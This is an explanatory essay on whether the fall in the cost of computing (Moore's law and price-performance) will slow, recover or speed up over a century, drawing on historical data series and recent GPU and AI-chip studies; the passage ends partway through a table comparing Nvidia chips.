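# Will Moore's law slow, recover or speed up over a century? Long-term compute trends and the far future

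## Why would someone who cares about the far future watch Moore's law?

Strictly, Moore's law is the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip every one to two years. The engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, described this pattern in 1965. People also use the name loosely for the exponential fall in the price of computing that accompanied it. By some measures, that price has fallen more slowly since the early 2000s, and people in the industry disagree about whether the law is dead, dying or merely changing.

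The question also matters to longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a key moral concern in deciding what to do now. In May 2020 Danny Hernandez, then a research scientist at OpenAI who measured progress in AI, argued that longtermists should watch Moore's law more closely than any other trend in computing. He made the argument in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

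Arden Koehler, who conducted the interview, asked what makes an AI chip an AI chip. Hernandez answered briefly that designers build it around the calculations that machine-learning researchers run, then said that he found the future of Moore's law more interesting. He called the gain from specialised chips an "offset", perhaps a large one, on top of the long-run trend. If that trend doubles the computing power a dollar buys every T years, then after t years a dollar buys A × 2^(t/T), where A is the starting amount, which a specialised design raises once. If ordinary chips double in computing power per dollar every two years, they catch up with a design a hundred times better in a little over 13 years. Hernandez thought that this had made most specialised chips a poor investment for decades, because a design two or four times better cost a lot of money and general-purpose processors beat it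 two to four years later.

By the same formula, an offset is worth more years when the trend is slower, which weakens the argument. With a four-year doubling, the hundredfold gain is worth 27 years, and if the doubling stops, it is worth more than anything else on the chart. Offsets can also accumulate. According to *Moore on Moore*, an essay in the newsletter The Chip Letter, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally showed in 2023 that a single Nvidia chip had become more than a thousand times faster at running AI models in a decade, and that better manufacturing accounted for only 2.5-fold of this. More compact ways of representing numbers had contributed over six times as much as manufacturing. Such gains may be one-offs, as the essay concedes. If so, Hernandez's ranking holds over a century, since a handful of one-time gains cannot keep up with a quantity that goes on doubling. But if designers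 keep finding new gains, the offsets become hard to distinguish from a trend.

Hernandez's case for the importance of the exponent was mostly historical. He said that someone in the 1960s who knew the trend would last could have predicted the internet and smartphones, and could have made 30- and 40-year investments in basic science. Koehler objected that the trend only predicts cheaper calculations, which is only part of what a forecaster would need to predict a smartphone. Hernandez replied with reasoning he attributed to people at DARPA, the US defence research agency. When their computers filled a warehouse, they could draw a curve to predict when a computer would fit on a desk, when it would fit in a pocket, and when it would be cheap enough that nearly everybody would want one. Depending on the exponent, he said, the phone in the pocket might have been 20 or 30 years away, or 500, or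 1,000.

That range is less extreme than it sounds. Doubling every two years for 30 years gives 15 doublings. Spreading those 15 doublings over 500 years means one every 33 years, or growth of about 2 per cent a year, which would be an ordinary rate for an economy.

Koehler's objection still partly holds, and Moore's own record is a fair test of it. In 1965 he predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and "personal portable communications equipment". In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers this the bravest technological prediction he knows of, because a "mini computer" of the day was the size of a desk. But Moore thought the home computer might turn out to be a terminal connected to a central machine, and those terminals are the closest his article comes to the internet. He could infer from the trend what would become affordable, but much less about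 what people would build with it.

Hernandez was talking about the next 20 to 30 years and left the link to the far future mostly implicit, but it seems to be AI. He argued that some capabilities may appear soon after enough computing power exists to support them, that nobody knows where these thresholds lie, and that a single tenfold increase could cross one. His example was the human brain, which he regards as roughly a chimpanzee brain scaled up fourfold, though he grants that people dispute this. If such thresholds exist, the growth rate of computing per dollar helps determine when they are reached. A capability that needs a thousand times more computing per dollar would arrive in 20 years if that figure doubles every two years, and in 40 if it doubles every four. Developers can also get more computing by spending more. The computation used to train AI systems has doubled every five to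 six months since 2010, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Hernandez said he was no hardware expert and wanted people who had built chips to make the forecasts.

### Components, speed and price

Moore worked out the original version of his law while running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, starting from cost. A chip with few components wastes its packaging. A chip with very many is likely to contain a defect, so fewer of the chips made will work. Each component costs least at some number in between. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 for the technology of the day and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for that to stop for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He had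 little data to go on. Brooks counts four real points on the graph, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Since 1959, the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these gave a factor of 640, but yearly doubling required about 65,000. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant that engineers had squeezed out space that held no components. Little of that space remained, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without it, he expected doubling to take about two years by the end of the decade, which made him the first person to announce a slowdown in Moore's law.

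Moore also quietly changed what he was counting, as Ilkka Tuomi complained in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). The 1965 law concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component, and the 1975 law concerned the most complex chip anyone could make. Tuomi also found that the doubling was uneven. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across several Pentium families. Tuomi concludes that the law was never valid. That seems too strong for the two-year version, because by his own arithmetic a steady two-year doubling from 1971 comes within about 10 million transistors of the Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million. The two-year version did well as a long-run average, but not as a guide to any particular five years.

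The familiar figure of 18 months refers to how often chip performance doubles. Moore said he never gave that figure and attributed it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who reasoned that if components doubled every two years and each transistor also got faster, performance would double in about a year and a half. This depended on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so that chips can run faster without getting hotter. The rule failed in the mid-2000s, and although the number of components kept rising, the easy gains in speed ended. Since then, manufacturers have shrunk transistors mainly to make them cheaper, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

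Hernandez meant a third measure, price-performance, and his evidence was the number of calculations that a dollar's worth of processor performs. The usual unit is FLOP/s per dollar, which is the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) a chip performs per second, divided by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts the price for inflation and holds the numerical precision fixed, so that old and new chips do the same kind of arithmetic. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, an AI chip that began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, after inflation. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

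Price-performance can improve faster or slower than component counts. Tuomi points out that inferring the price of computing from component counts requires assuming that extra components turn into useful work, that the rest of the machine and its software keep pace, and that the market cuts prices at the same rate. Any of these assumptions can fail. A better design can also make computing cheaper without adding transistors. Price-performance, the trend that interested Hernandez, may therefore keep improving even if transistors have stopped shrinking on schedule and the strict form of Moore's law has ended.

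### Doubling times and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time is constant. The usual shortcut, which the science teachers' association NSTA calls the "rule of 70", is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate to get the doubling time. This works well for populations and savings accounts but badly for computers, whose growth rates are too high. For annual growth g, the exact doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Doubling every two years means growing 41 per cent a year, and doubling every four years means growing 19 per cent.

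Single technologies rarely sustain exponential growth. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* says they commonly follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly and almost exponentially, then levelling off towards a limit. It names Moore's law as an important exception so far. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate is k(1 − P/L), where k is the initial rate, P is present performance and L is the ceiling. A technology at 1 per cent of its ceiling still grows at 99 per cent of its initial rate, so nobody could detect the ceiling from the data. If its performance initially doubled every two years, it will reach half its ceiling about 13 years after that point, and its growth rate will have fallen to half the initial rate.

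Moore's law has been a long exponential even though each technology behind it levels off. Hernandez's explanation was that there are many S-curves underneath it, "a lot of things that died and no longer got better", and that each time engineers found something new to replace them. The cleverness that Moore saw running out in 1975 was an early example. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, lists later ones. Flat transistors gave way to fin-shaped ones around 2012, and these are now giving way to designs in which the controlling electrode wraps all the way round the channel. Chipmakers printed circuits with 193-nanometre ultraviolet light until it reached its limits, and by 2020 had moved to 13.5 nanometres. The trend stays smooth only if each replacement is ready at roughly the time its predecessor stalls, and no law of nature guarantees that the next one will be.

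### Which part is the aberration?

In his one remark about the very long run, Hernandez said it could be that when people look back a hundred years from now, "our current thing is an aberration". This can be read in two ways, which lead to opposite expectations.

In the full transcript, "aberration" fairly clearly refers to the slowdown in Moore's law. Hernandez has just said that processors became twice as good per dollar every two years from 1960 until some time in the 2000s, when the exponent changed. He does not know whether the trend will slow further or recover, and he mentions that a new kind of hardware might take over. After the word "aberration", he adds that Moore's law "just goes back to its old speed or speeds up".

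80,000 Hours also printed the remark as a highlight at the top of the page, without the account of the slowdown. There it comes straight after the thought that the exponent may fall or disappear, and the talk of zooming out on the history of humanity suggests that the exponential growth itself is the aberration, a century or so of rapid doubling between thousands of years with hardly any computing and a plateau. This is a poor interpretation of Hernandez, because it doesn't fit the phrase about the old speed, but the hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously.

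The two readings depend on largely different evidence. Whether the slowdown is temporary depends on how far the rate has actually fallen and what might replace today's transistors, while physical limits and how long anyone can pay for more doublings determine whether the exponential is a short episode. Both readings could be right, since price-performance might return to its old rate of improvement in the 2040s and then stop improving for good in the 2080s.

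### What the exponent decides

The table shows price-performance in some possible futures, with today's level set at 1. The figures are arithmetic only and don't account for physical or financial limits that might rule out the larger numbers.

| Future | Doubling time | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops now | none | 1 | 1 |
| Slower exponent | 4 years | about 180 | 3×10⁷ |
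| Slow for 20 years, then the old rate | 4 years, then 2 | about 1,000 | 4×10¹³ |
| Old rate for 30 years, then stops | 2 years, then none | about 33,000 | about 33,000 |
| Old rate throughout | 2 years | about 33,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Faster | 1 year | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |

If price-performance doubled every four years instead of every two for twenty years, then returned to its old rate, it would be 32 times lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a delay of ten years at the old rate, so a slowdown that fills a whole career could look like a small aberration on a chart covering a century. If the change to four-year doubling were permanent, price-performance after a century would be about 30 million times lower than with two-year doubling.

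The two futures that begin with 30 years of growth at the old rate are identical until growth stops in one of them. Nobody could tell them apart before then by watching price-performance, so anyone who wants to know which one is coming has to look at the chips and the factories.

Small errors in the doubling time also compound into large differences over decades. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 rose by about 49 per cent a year. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the old rate, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Over 30 years, doubling every 2.3 years gives about an 8,000-fold improvement, while doubling every 1.4 years gives nearly 3 million-fold. Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar barely rose until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell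 chips. Three years of data on specialised chips are not enough to tell whether this is a new exponent or another of Hernandez's offsets.

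## How fast did computing get cheaper before 2005?

We can check Hernandez's old rate, a doubling every two years from 1960 until the early 2000s, against the prices of old machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted the computing power per $1,000 of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The economist William Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, started from an earlier version of that list. He found it poorly documented and partly wrong, so he began checking it against original sources. His finished study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), covers 253 devices and starts with a clerk doing sums by hand.

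### One scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus took hand calculation as his unit. Somebody who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds, and multiplies two in 80 seconds, has one unit of computer power. Before the Second World War nearly all commercial machines only added, so he measured them by the time an addition took. Where a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator added repeatedly. To put these machines on the same scale as later ones he used a formula of Moravec's:

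power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The divisor is the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication, about 16 seconds for the person with the pencil. The number being divided is an estimate of how much information each operation handles, so a machine that works on longer numbers scores higher.

For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, Nordhaus used an index by Kenneth Knight of the research organisation RAND. Knight included the time machines spent reading data and writing results, and calibrated his index to real scientific and commercial programs. For later machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, standard sets of programs that testers run and time. By 2000, one leading set included programs that played chess, compressed files and recognised faces.

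Linking many different tests into one chained index could let errors build up. As a check, Nordhaus's colleague Ray Fair timed a 1.7 GHz Dell doing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Applying Moravec's formula directly to those timings made the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The chained index gave 410 billion, so the two methods agreed well for plain arithmetic.

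To get from speed to cost, Nordhaus calculated each machine's hourly cost from 10 per cent interest and 10 per cent depreciation a year, spread over 2,000 hours of annual use, plus running costs. A $1,000 machine therefore costs ten cents an hour before running costs. He then adjusted for inflation in two ways, dividing by a general price index to get the cost in 2006 dollars and by the wage to get it in hours of work. In his view, using the wage compares computing directly with the labour it competes with, and avoids the circularity of using a general price index that already includes computers.

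A million units of calculation by hand took 278 hours and cost about $458 in 2006 dollars. Between 1850 and 2006, the speed of calculation rose about 2 trillion-fold, the number of calculations a dollar could buy about 7 trillion-fold, and the number an hour's wage could buy about 73 trillion-fold. The increase per hour's wage was about ten times the increase per dollar because wages rose that much more than prices. His abstract gives the range of improvement as 1.7 to 76 trillion-fold.

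### The break in the 1940s

Nearly all of this gain came after 1945. The median machine of 1900 to 1939 was 18 times as fast as hand calculation but made calculation only five times cheaper, presumably because an office still paid the clerk and now had to buy the machine too. In Nordhaus's regression, the cost fell by 0.6 per cent a year before 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from no fall, and by 45 per cent a year in the decade after. The break most likely came in 1944, though he could not rule out the years on either side. Moravec attributes the speed-up to lower inertia. Small, light parts switch faster than heavy ones, and in a few decades engineers went from moving gears to moving electrical contacts and then electrons.

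The break is much smaller in Moravec's own numbers. He estimated that pre-war calculators gained a thousandfold in speed over hand calculation between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980, he estimated that computing per dollar rose a millionfold, doubling every two years. Nordhaus put the best pre-war machines at only 10 to 100 times hand speed. His estimate deserves more weight because he went back to the documents, but the evidence is still limited. He found price and performance data that he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and the estimates for some early machines differed by a factor of three.

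It is also uncertain whether the change was sudden. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested several curves on data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. A single exponential did not fit. Two exponentials joined at a breakpoint fitted well, but so did a smooth curve whose doubling time shrinks continuously, and they could not reject either in favour of the other. Progress was clearly slower before the war, but the case for an abrupt break in 1944 is weaker.

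After the war the rate varied widely. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, so his 45 per cent a year is equivalent to ordinary annual growth of 57 per cent. The table converts his rates to doubling times, by dividing 0.693 by the rate, and compares them with the doubling times by decade in Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998).

| Period | Nordhaus: yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Nordhaus: doubling time | Moravec: doubling time |
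|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | about 4 years (speed, 1900–40) |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years | 2 years, then 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.5 years, then about 1 |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1 year (to 1997) |

### Many charts, few lists

Other long series seem to confirm the post-war average. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected several of them. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014) report that instructions per second per dollar rose by 14.2 orders of magnitude between 1940 and 2014, or a doubling every 1.6 years. An early version of Nordhaus's study gives a doubling time of 1.5 years,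 and a 2008 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gives 1.7.

The agreement is less impressive because all these charts rely mainly on two lists of machines, one by Moravec and one by John McCallum. Koh and Magee took most of their data from Moravec, and Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data with processor listings from hardware websites. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* also lists Moravec's book and data file among the sources for Ray Kurzweil's well-known chart, in which he sees the growth itself accelerating. Sandberg and Bostrom used McCallum's list, *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*. Nordhaus, whose study is the biggest, used both lists. He took most of the data for his early version from Moravec and relied on McCallum for machines up to 2003.

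The series disagree about the period before 1940, where the data are worst. AI Impacts reads Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart as showing that computing became about 250 times cheaper over 48 years, with the price halving about every six years, while Nordhaus found almost no improvement.

The economist Robert Gordon (1990), in *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, comes closer to a real second opinion. He used hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic of a computer, such as speed or memory, to track the price of a fixed bundle of characteristics from year to year. For mainframes and minicomputers, the price fell by 21.8 per cent a year from 1951 to 1984, a factor of about 1,300. American prices roughly quadrupled over those years, so the gain after correcting for inflation is about 5,000-fold, a doubling every 2.7 years. Nordhaus's rates for the same 33 years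 compound to a gain of about 110,000-fold.

Nordhaus offers two reasons for gaps of this kind. Hedonic indexes price a computer's components instead of the work it does, and newer computers do much more than calculate. In late 2005 the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218, and the rest paid for other items, including the disk, case and software. But he estimates that excluding those extras would only raise the yearly fall in price since 1965 from 45 to 48 per cent. Most of the gap must then come from what each method counts as performance, and definitions of a "better computer" are loose enough for the methods to differ widely.

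### Which machine, and at what price?

Some flaws in the record have little effect on the estimated growth rate. Early prices are uncertain. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), a blog post that reworks Knight's data, points out that Knight never explained where his rental prices came from, and Gordon warns that makers may discount an old model while still reporting its list price. But a constant discount has no effect on a growth rate, and discounts that rose from nothing to half price over 30 years would add only one doubling to a period that had about 20. Valve computers were also unreliable. According to The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* (2023), they were calculating for only 50 to 60 per cent of the day, which is again a factor of two at most.

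The same errors distort the figure for a single decade much more. At a two-year doubling time, computing per dollar improves 32-fold in ten years. If the estimates at one end of the decade are off by a factor of three, the measured doubling time could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.9 years.

The choice of machine can easily cause an error that large. In the 1960s the industry spoke of Grosch's law, which held that a computer's performance rises with the square of its cost. A machine that cost four times as much would run 16 times as fast, so each calculation would cost a quarter as much. In Knight's data for 1963 to 1967, large machines had an even bigger advantage, with performance rising as cost to the power of 2.5 to 3.1. By the early 2000s the advantage had reversed. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer with a 2002 list price of $50 million cost about 34 times as much per unit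 of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

A sample that shifts from large machines to small ones will therefore understate progress while large machines give more computing per dollar. This may have happened in Nordhaus's data. His median machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s and had half the memory, which suggests that cheap small computers were entering the sample. The slowest post-war period in the table, 1975 to 1985, falls at the same time. When he compared typical machines from each decade instead of fitting a regression, the slowdown began in the 1960s, and he left its timing and cause open.

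The measured rate also depends on whether a series follows typical machines or the best ones. Nagy and colleagues, following Koh and Magee, kept only machines that set a record, whereas Nordhaus's regression uses the whole range. Nordhaus noted in 2002 that the price of a calculation had once varied widely between devices but by then varied little. The typical machine must therefore have improved faster than the best one.

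The measured rate also depends on the tasks used to compare machines. Nordhaus argues that his index, if anything, understates progress, because computers can now do things, such as simulate the weather, that were unavailable at any price in 1900. For recent machines, though, the index may overstate progress. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar doubled every 1.3 years on a benchmark built around everyday PC software, compared with every 1.1 years on his index. Nordhaus also compared two benchmarks' results for the same 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999. One showed improvement of 24 per cent a year and the other 38 per cent, and the sources of the results did not explain the difference.

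All of these measures cover only calculation, but storage and data handling made up most of the cost of some systems, according to The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* Memory did not always keep pace with processors. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote a standard textbook as saying that the capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then slowed in 1998 to doubling every two years. This slowdown came in the middle of the period when processors were improving fastest.

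### Was there an old rate?

Two years is a defensible round number for the doubling time before 2005, but few decades in that period match it. Nordhaus's rates for 1960 to 2005 compound to a gain of about 2 billion-fold, or a doubling every year and a half. Hernandez's two-year doubling would have given 6 million-fold over the same period. In Nordhaus's table, the doubling time is close to two years only from 1965 to 1975. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for floating-point operations, the closest of these series to the measure people now use for AI, show slower growth. AI Impacts reports that operations per second per dollar in that data rose tenfold every 7.7 years, or doubled every 2.3 years.

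The lull around 1980 is a shaky precedent for Hernandez's hope that a slowdown can be an aberration. If the lull was real, computing's doubling time lengthened to three years for a decade, and computing then had its fastest decade on record. Sandberg and Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s followed by a recovery, but they used the list that Nordhaus drew on, and Moravec's figures show no lull.

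Whether progress slowed after 2005 also depends on the baseline. Nordhaus estimates that price-performance doubled about every year from 1985 to 2005, so a return to doubling every two years would be half that rate, but it would still be faster than the rate from 1975 to 1985.

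## Has the trend slowed since 2005?

Progress in ordinary processors has slowed badly, originally because of heat. For the chips that run AI, whether it has slowed depends on the measure. At a fixed numerical precision, the computing power a dollar buys in a graphics chip has doubled roughly every two to two and a half years. That is close to Hernandez's old rate but well below the pace of the two decades before 2005.

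### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor works in steps, and its clock frequency is the number of steps per second. In personal computers this rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion (2 GHz) in 2000. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly

power = N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors that switch at each step, C is the charge each one needs per volt, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency.

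In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30 per cent smaller and cut the voltage (V) by the same proportion. Capacitance (C) falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, while the frequency (f) can rise by a factor of 1.43 because smaller transistors switch faster. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power and takes up 0.49 times the area, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 43 per cent faster and gets no hotter. In the early 1970s a new manufacturing generation arrived about every 18 months, according to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024).

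But the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on only above a threshold voltage, and the supply has to stay well above that threshold for it to switch quickly. Engineers can lower the threshold too, but then the current that leaks through the transistor when it is off grows exponentially. Dennard's rule ignored this leakage. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink and faster clock leave each transistor using as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 ≈ 1) in half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

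Chipmakers had departed from the rule for years before it failed, cutting voltage by less than it required. By the early 1990s processors gave off more heat per unit of area than the coil of a hot plate, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), and the figure kept rising for about another decade. In 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes the cancellations to a "power wall" at around 4 GHz. Clock speeds have risen slowly since, from 3 GHz in 2008 to between 5 and 6 GHz in 2022, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). If they had kept growing at the 1981 to 2000 rate, they would have reached about 250 GHz.

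Heat remains a problem even when clock speed stays constant. With each generation, a transistor uses 0.7 times as much power, but the chip holds twice as many, so running them all produces 40 per cent more heat. Designers therefore have to leave some transistors switched off, or "dark", at any moment, as *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) explains.

### Many cores, then matrix units

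Because power depends on V² × f, two slow processors can do more work than one fast one using the same power. If a designer cuts a core's frequency and voltage by 20 per cent, its power falls to 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51 of what it was. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and do up to 1.6 times the work. But this gain depends on dividing the work between them. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster, a limit the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967.

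Graphics processors, or GPUs, take the idea much further. Drawing a picture means doing the same calculation for many points, so a GPU has thousands of simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which can be split among cores just as well.

Nvidia then adapted its GPUs to AI in steps, which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues describe in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). In 2016 the company added hardware for 16-bit numbers (FP16), which need half the memory of 32-bit numbers (FP32) and less circuitry. In 2017 it added "tensor cores", units that each multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in a single step. Each step performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, while an ordinary core performs one of each. From 2020 the tensor cores could also exploit sparsity, which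 doubles their theoretical speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. The 2024 generation handles 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits generally doubles the operations per second.

### Ordinary processors

The best evidence on conventional processors comes from *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. Coyle and Hampton took scores from SPEC, an industry-standard set of benchmarks based on real applications, and linked three editions of it using machines tested on more than one. SPEC gives separate scores for speed (the time to finish one task) and rate (the number of tasks finished in a given time), and extra cores help mainly with rate. Coyle and Hampton matched these scores to inflation-adjusted chip prices and fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015.

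They give their rates in base-10 logarithms, so the decline they report of "8 per cent a year" in the cost of GPU computing means that a dollar bought 21 per cent more computing each year. The table converts their rates to doubling times for computing per dollar.

| Measure | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, whole numbers | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Many tasks, floating point | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
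| One task, whole numbers | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years (could be no gain) |
| One task, floating point | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |
| Average of the four | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| GPUs, 32-bit (from 2006) | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Processors and GPUs, with GPUs reaching half of use | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier", but their own price estimates show an earlier slowdown. The doubling time lengthened after 2005 on all four benchmarks, significantly so on three, and nearly all the slowdown in the combined index with heavy GPU use comes in 2005. The number of tasks a chip could finish in a given time kept growing at the old pace until about 2015, because manufacturers kept adding cores, but the price of a given amount of work fell more slowly than before.

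The exact dates deserve little weight. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had just ended and 2015 because it spaced the breaks evenly, so their method could not have found a break in 2010. The fast baseline covers only five years, although it fits Nordhaus's doubling time of 1.1 years for 1995 to 2006. Coyle and Hampton suspect that AI demand and pandemic shortages raised the cost of floating-point work after 2015, though the slowdown began before the pandemic.

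Growth in supercomputer performance slowed at a date between the two. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) studied the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest machines among those their owners submit. It found a clear break in 2013, after which performance doubled only about every two years, the pace of Moore's law. An earlier study by the list's compilers, which excluded machines that mix types of processor, had put the slowdown in 2008. The TOP500 is weak evidence about price, because a laboratory can rise in the ranking by spending more, and owners now replace their machines less often. Its energy figures are more informative. The most efficient machine went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, a doubling about every two and a half years, compared with every 18 months historically.

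### Graphics processors and AI chips

Before its study of recent chip sales, Epoch AI collected prices and specifications for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar each month, and 2.07 years for 26 models that researchers had used for notable machine-learning systems. This last estimate is the most relevant to AI but also the least certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.1 years. Epoch AI preferred an estimate of 2.5 years because it suspected that the faster trend partly reflected AI researchers switching to better GPUs, which would make progress look faster than it was.

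A single trend line also hides changes of pace. The GPU rows in the table above come from the same Epoch AI data. When Coyle and Hampton allowed for a break in 2015, they found that the doubling time rose from 2.1 years to 3.7. However, neither study's 32-bit figures include tensor cores, where Nvidia's designers were by then making their largest gains.

Del Sozzo and colleagues assembled data on 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential to each characteristic. They used peak theoretical performance and switched each series to tensor cores as soon as Nvidia offered them.

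| Characteristic | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit performance | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit performance | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3 to 3.4 years |
| Release price | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 15 years |

Prices rose too, so performance per dollar grew more slowly, by 40.8 per cent a year at 16 bits and 31.3 per cent at 32 bits, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years. Those figures aren't adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 2.5 per cent a year over the period, and adjusting for that shortens the doubling times to about 1.9 and 2.3 years. When Del Sozzo and colleagues looked only at the best GPU of each year, performance rose faster but performance per dollar rose two or three percentage points more slowly, because the best chips had become so expensive.

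Performance per watt improved faster, rising by 55 per cent a year for the best GPUs at 16 bits, a doubling every 1.57 years. Most of these series, including the one from Our World in Data, cover only the purchase price and leave out electricity and cooling. If the energy needed for each calculation has been falling faster than the purchase cost, leaving out energy has not made progress look better than it was, at least while electricity prices are steady.

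Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance at 16 bits grew by 62 per cent a year. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives Epoch AI's figure as 36 per cent. Epoch AI covered more makers and models and analysed tensor cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the wider coverage gives too much weight to chips few people use, and they object to the separate analysis because tensor cores compete with other circuits for space on the chip. But the two nearly agree on performance per dollar at 32 bits, where Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 31 per cent a year and Epoch AI found 30.

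The evidence for a slowdown is strongest in memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, grew by only 7.8 per cent a year per dollar before correcting for inflation, doubling about every nine years. Faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data, and chips running large language models often have to wait because they reread the model's parameters for each step of output. Performance at 64-bit precision, which some scientists need, has also suffered. On Nvidia's best chips, it peaked in 2022 and has since fallen.

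### One pair of chips, four answers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, has long argued that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law. In early versions of "Huang's law", the claimed gain in performance was 25-fold in five years. In a 2024 version, it was a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the P100 figure is for 16-bit operations, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit operations with sparsity. The table compares the same two chips with advantages removed one at a time.

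| What one counts | Gain, 2016–24 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Operations at the lowest precision, with sparsity | 1,050-fold | 0.8 years |
| The same, without sparsity | 530-fold | 0.9 years |
| 16-bit operations on both chips | 130-fold | 1.1 years |
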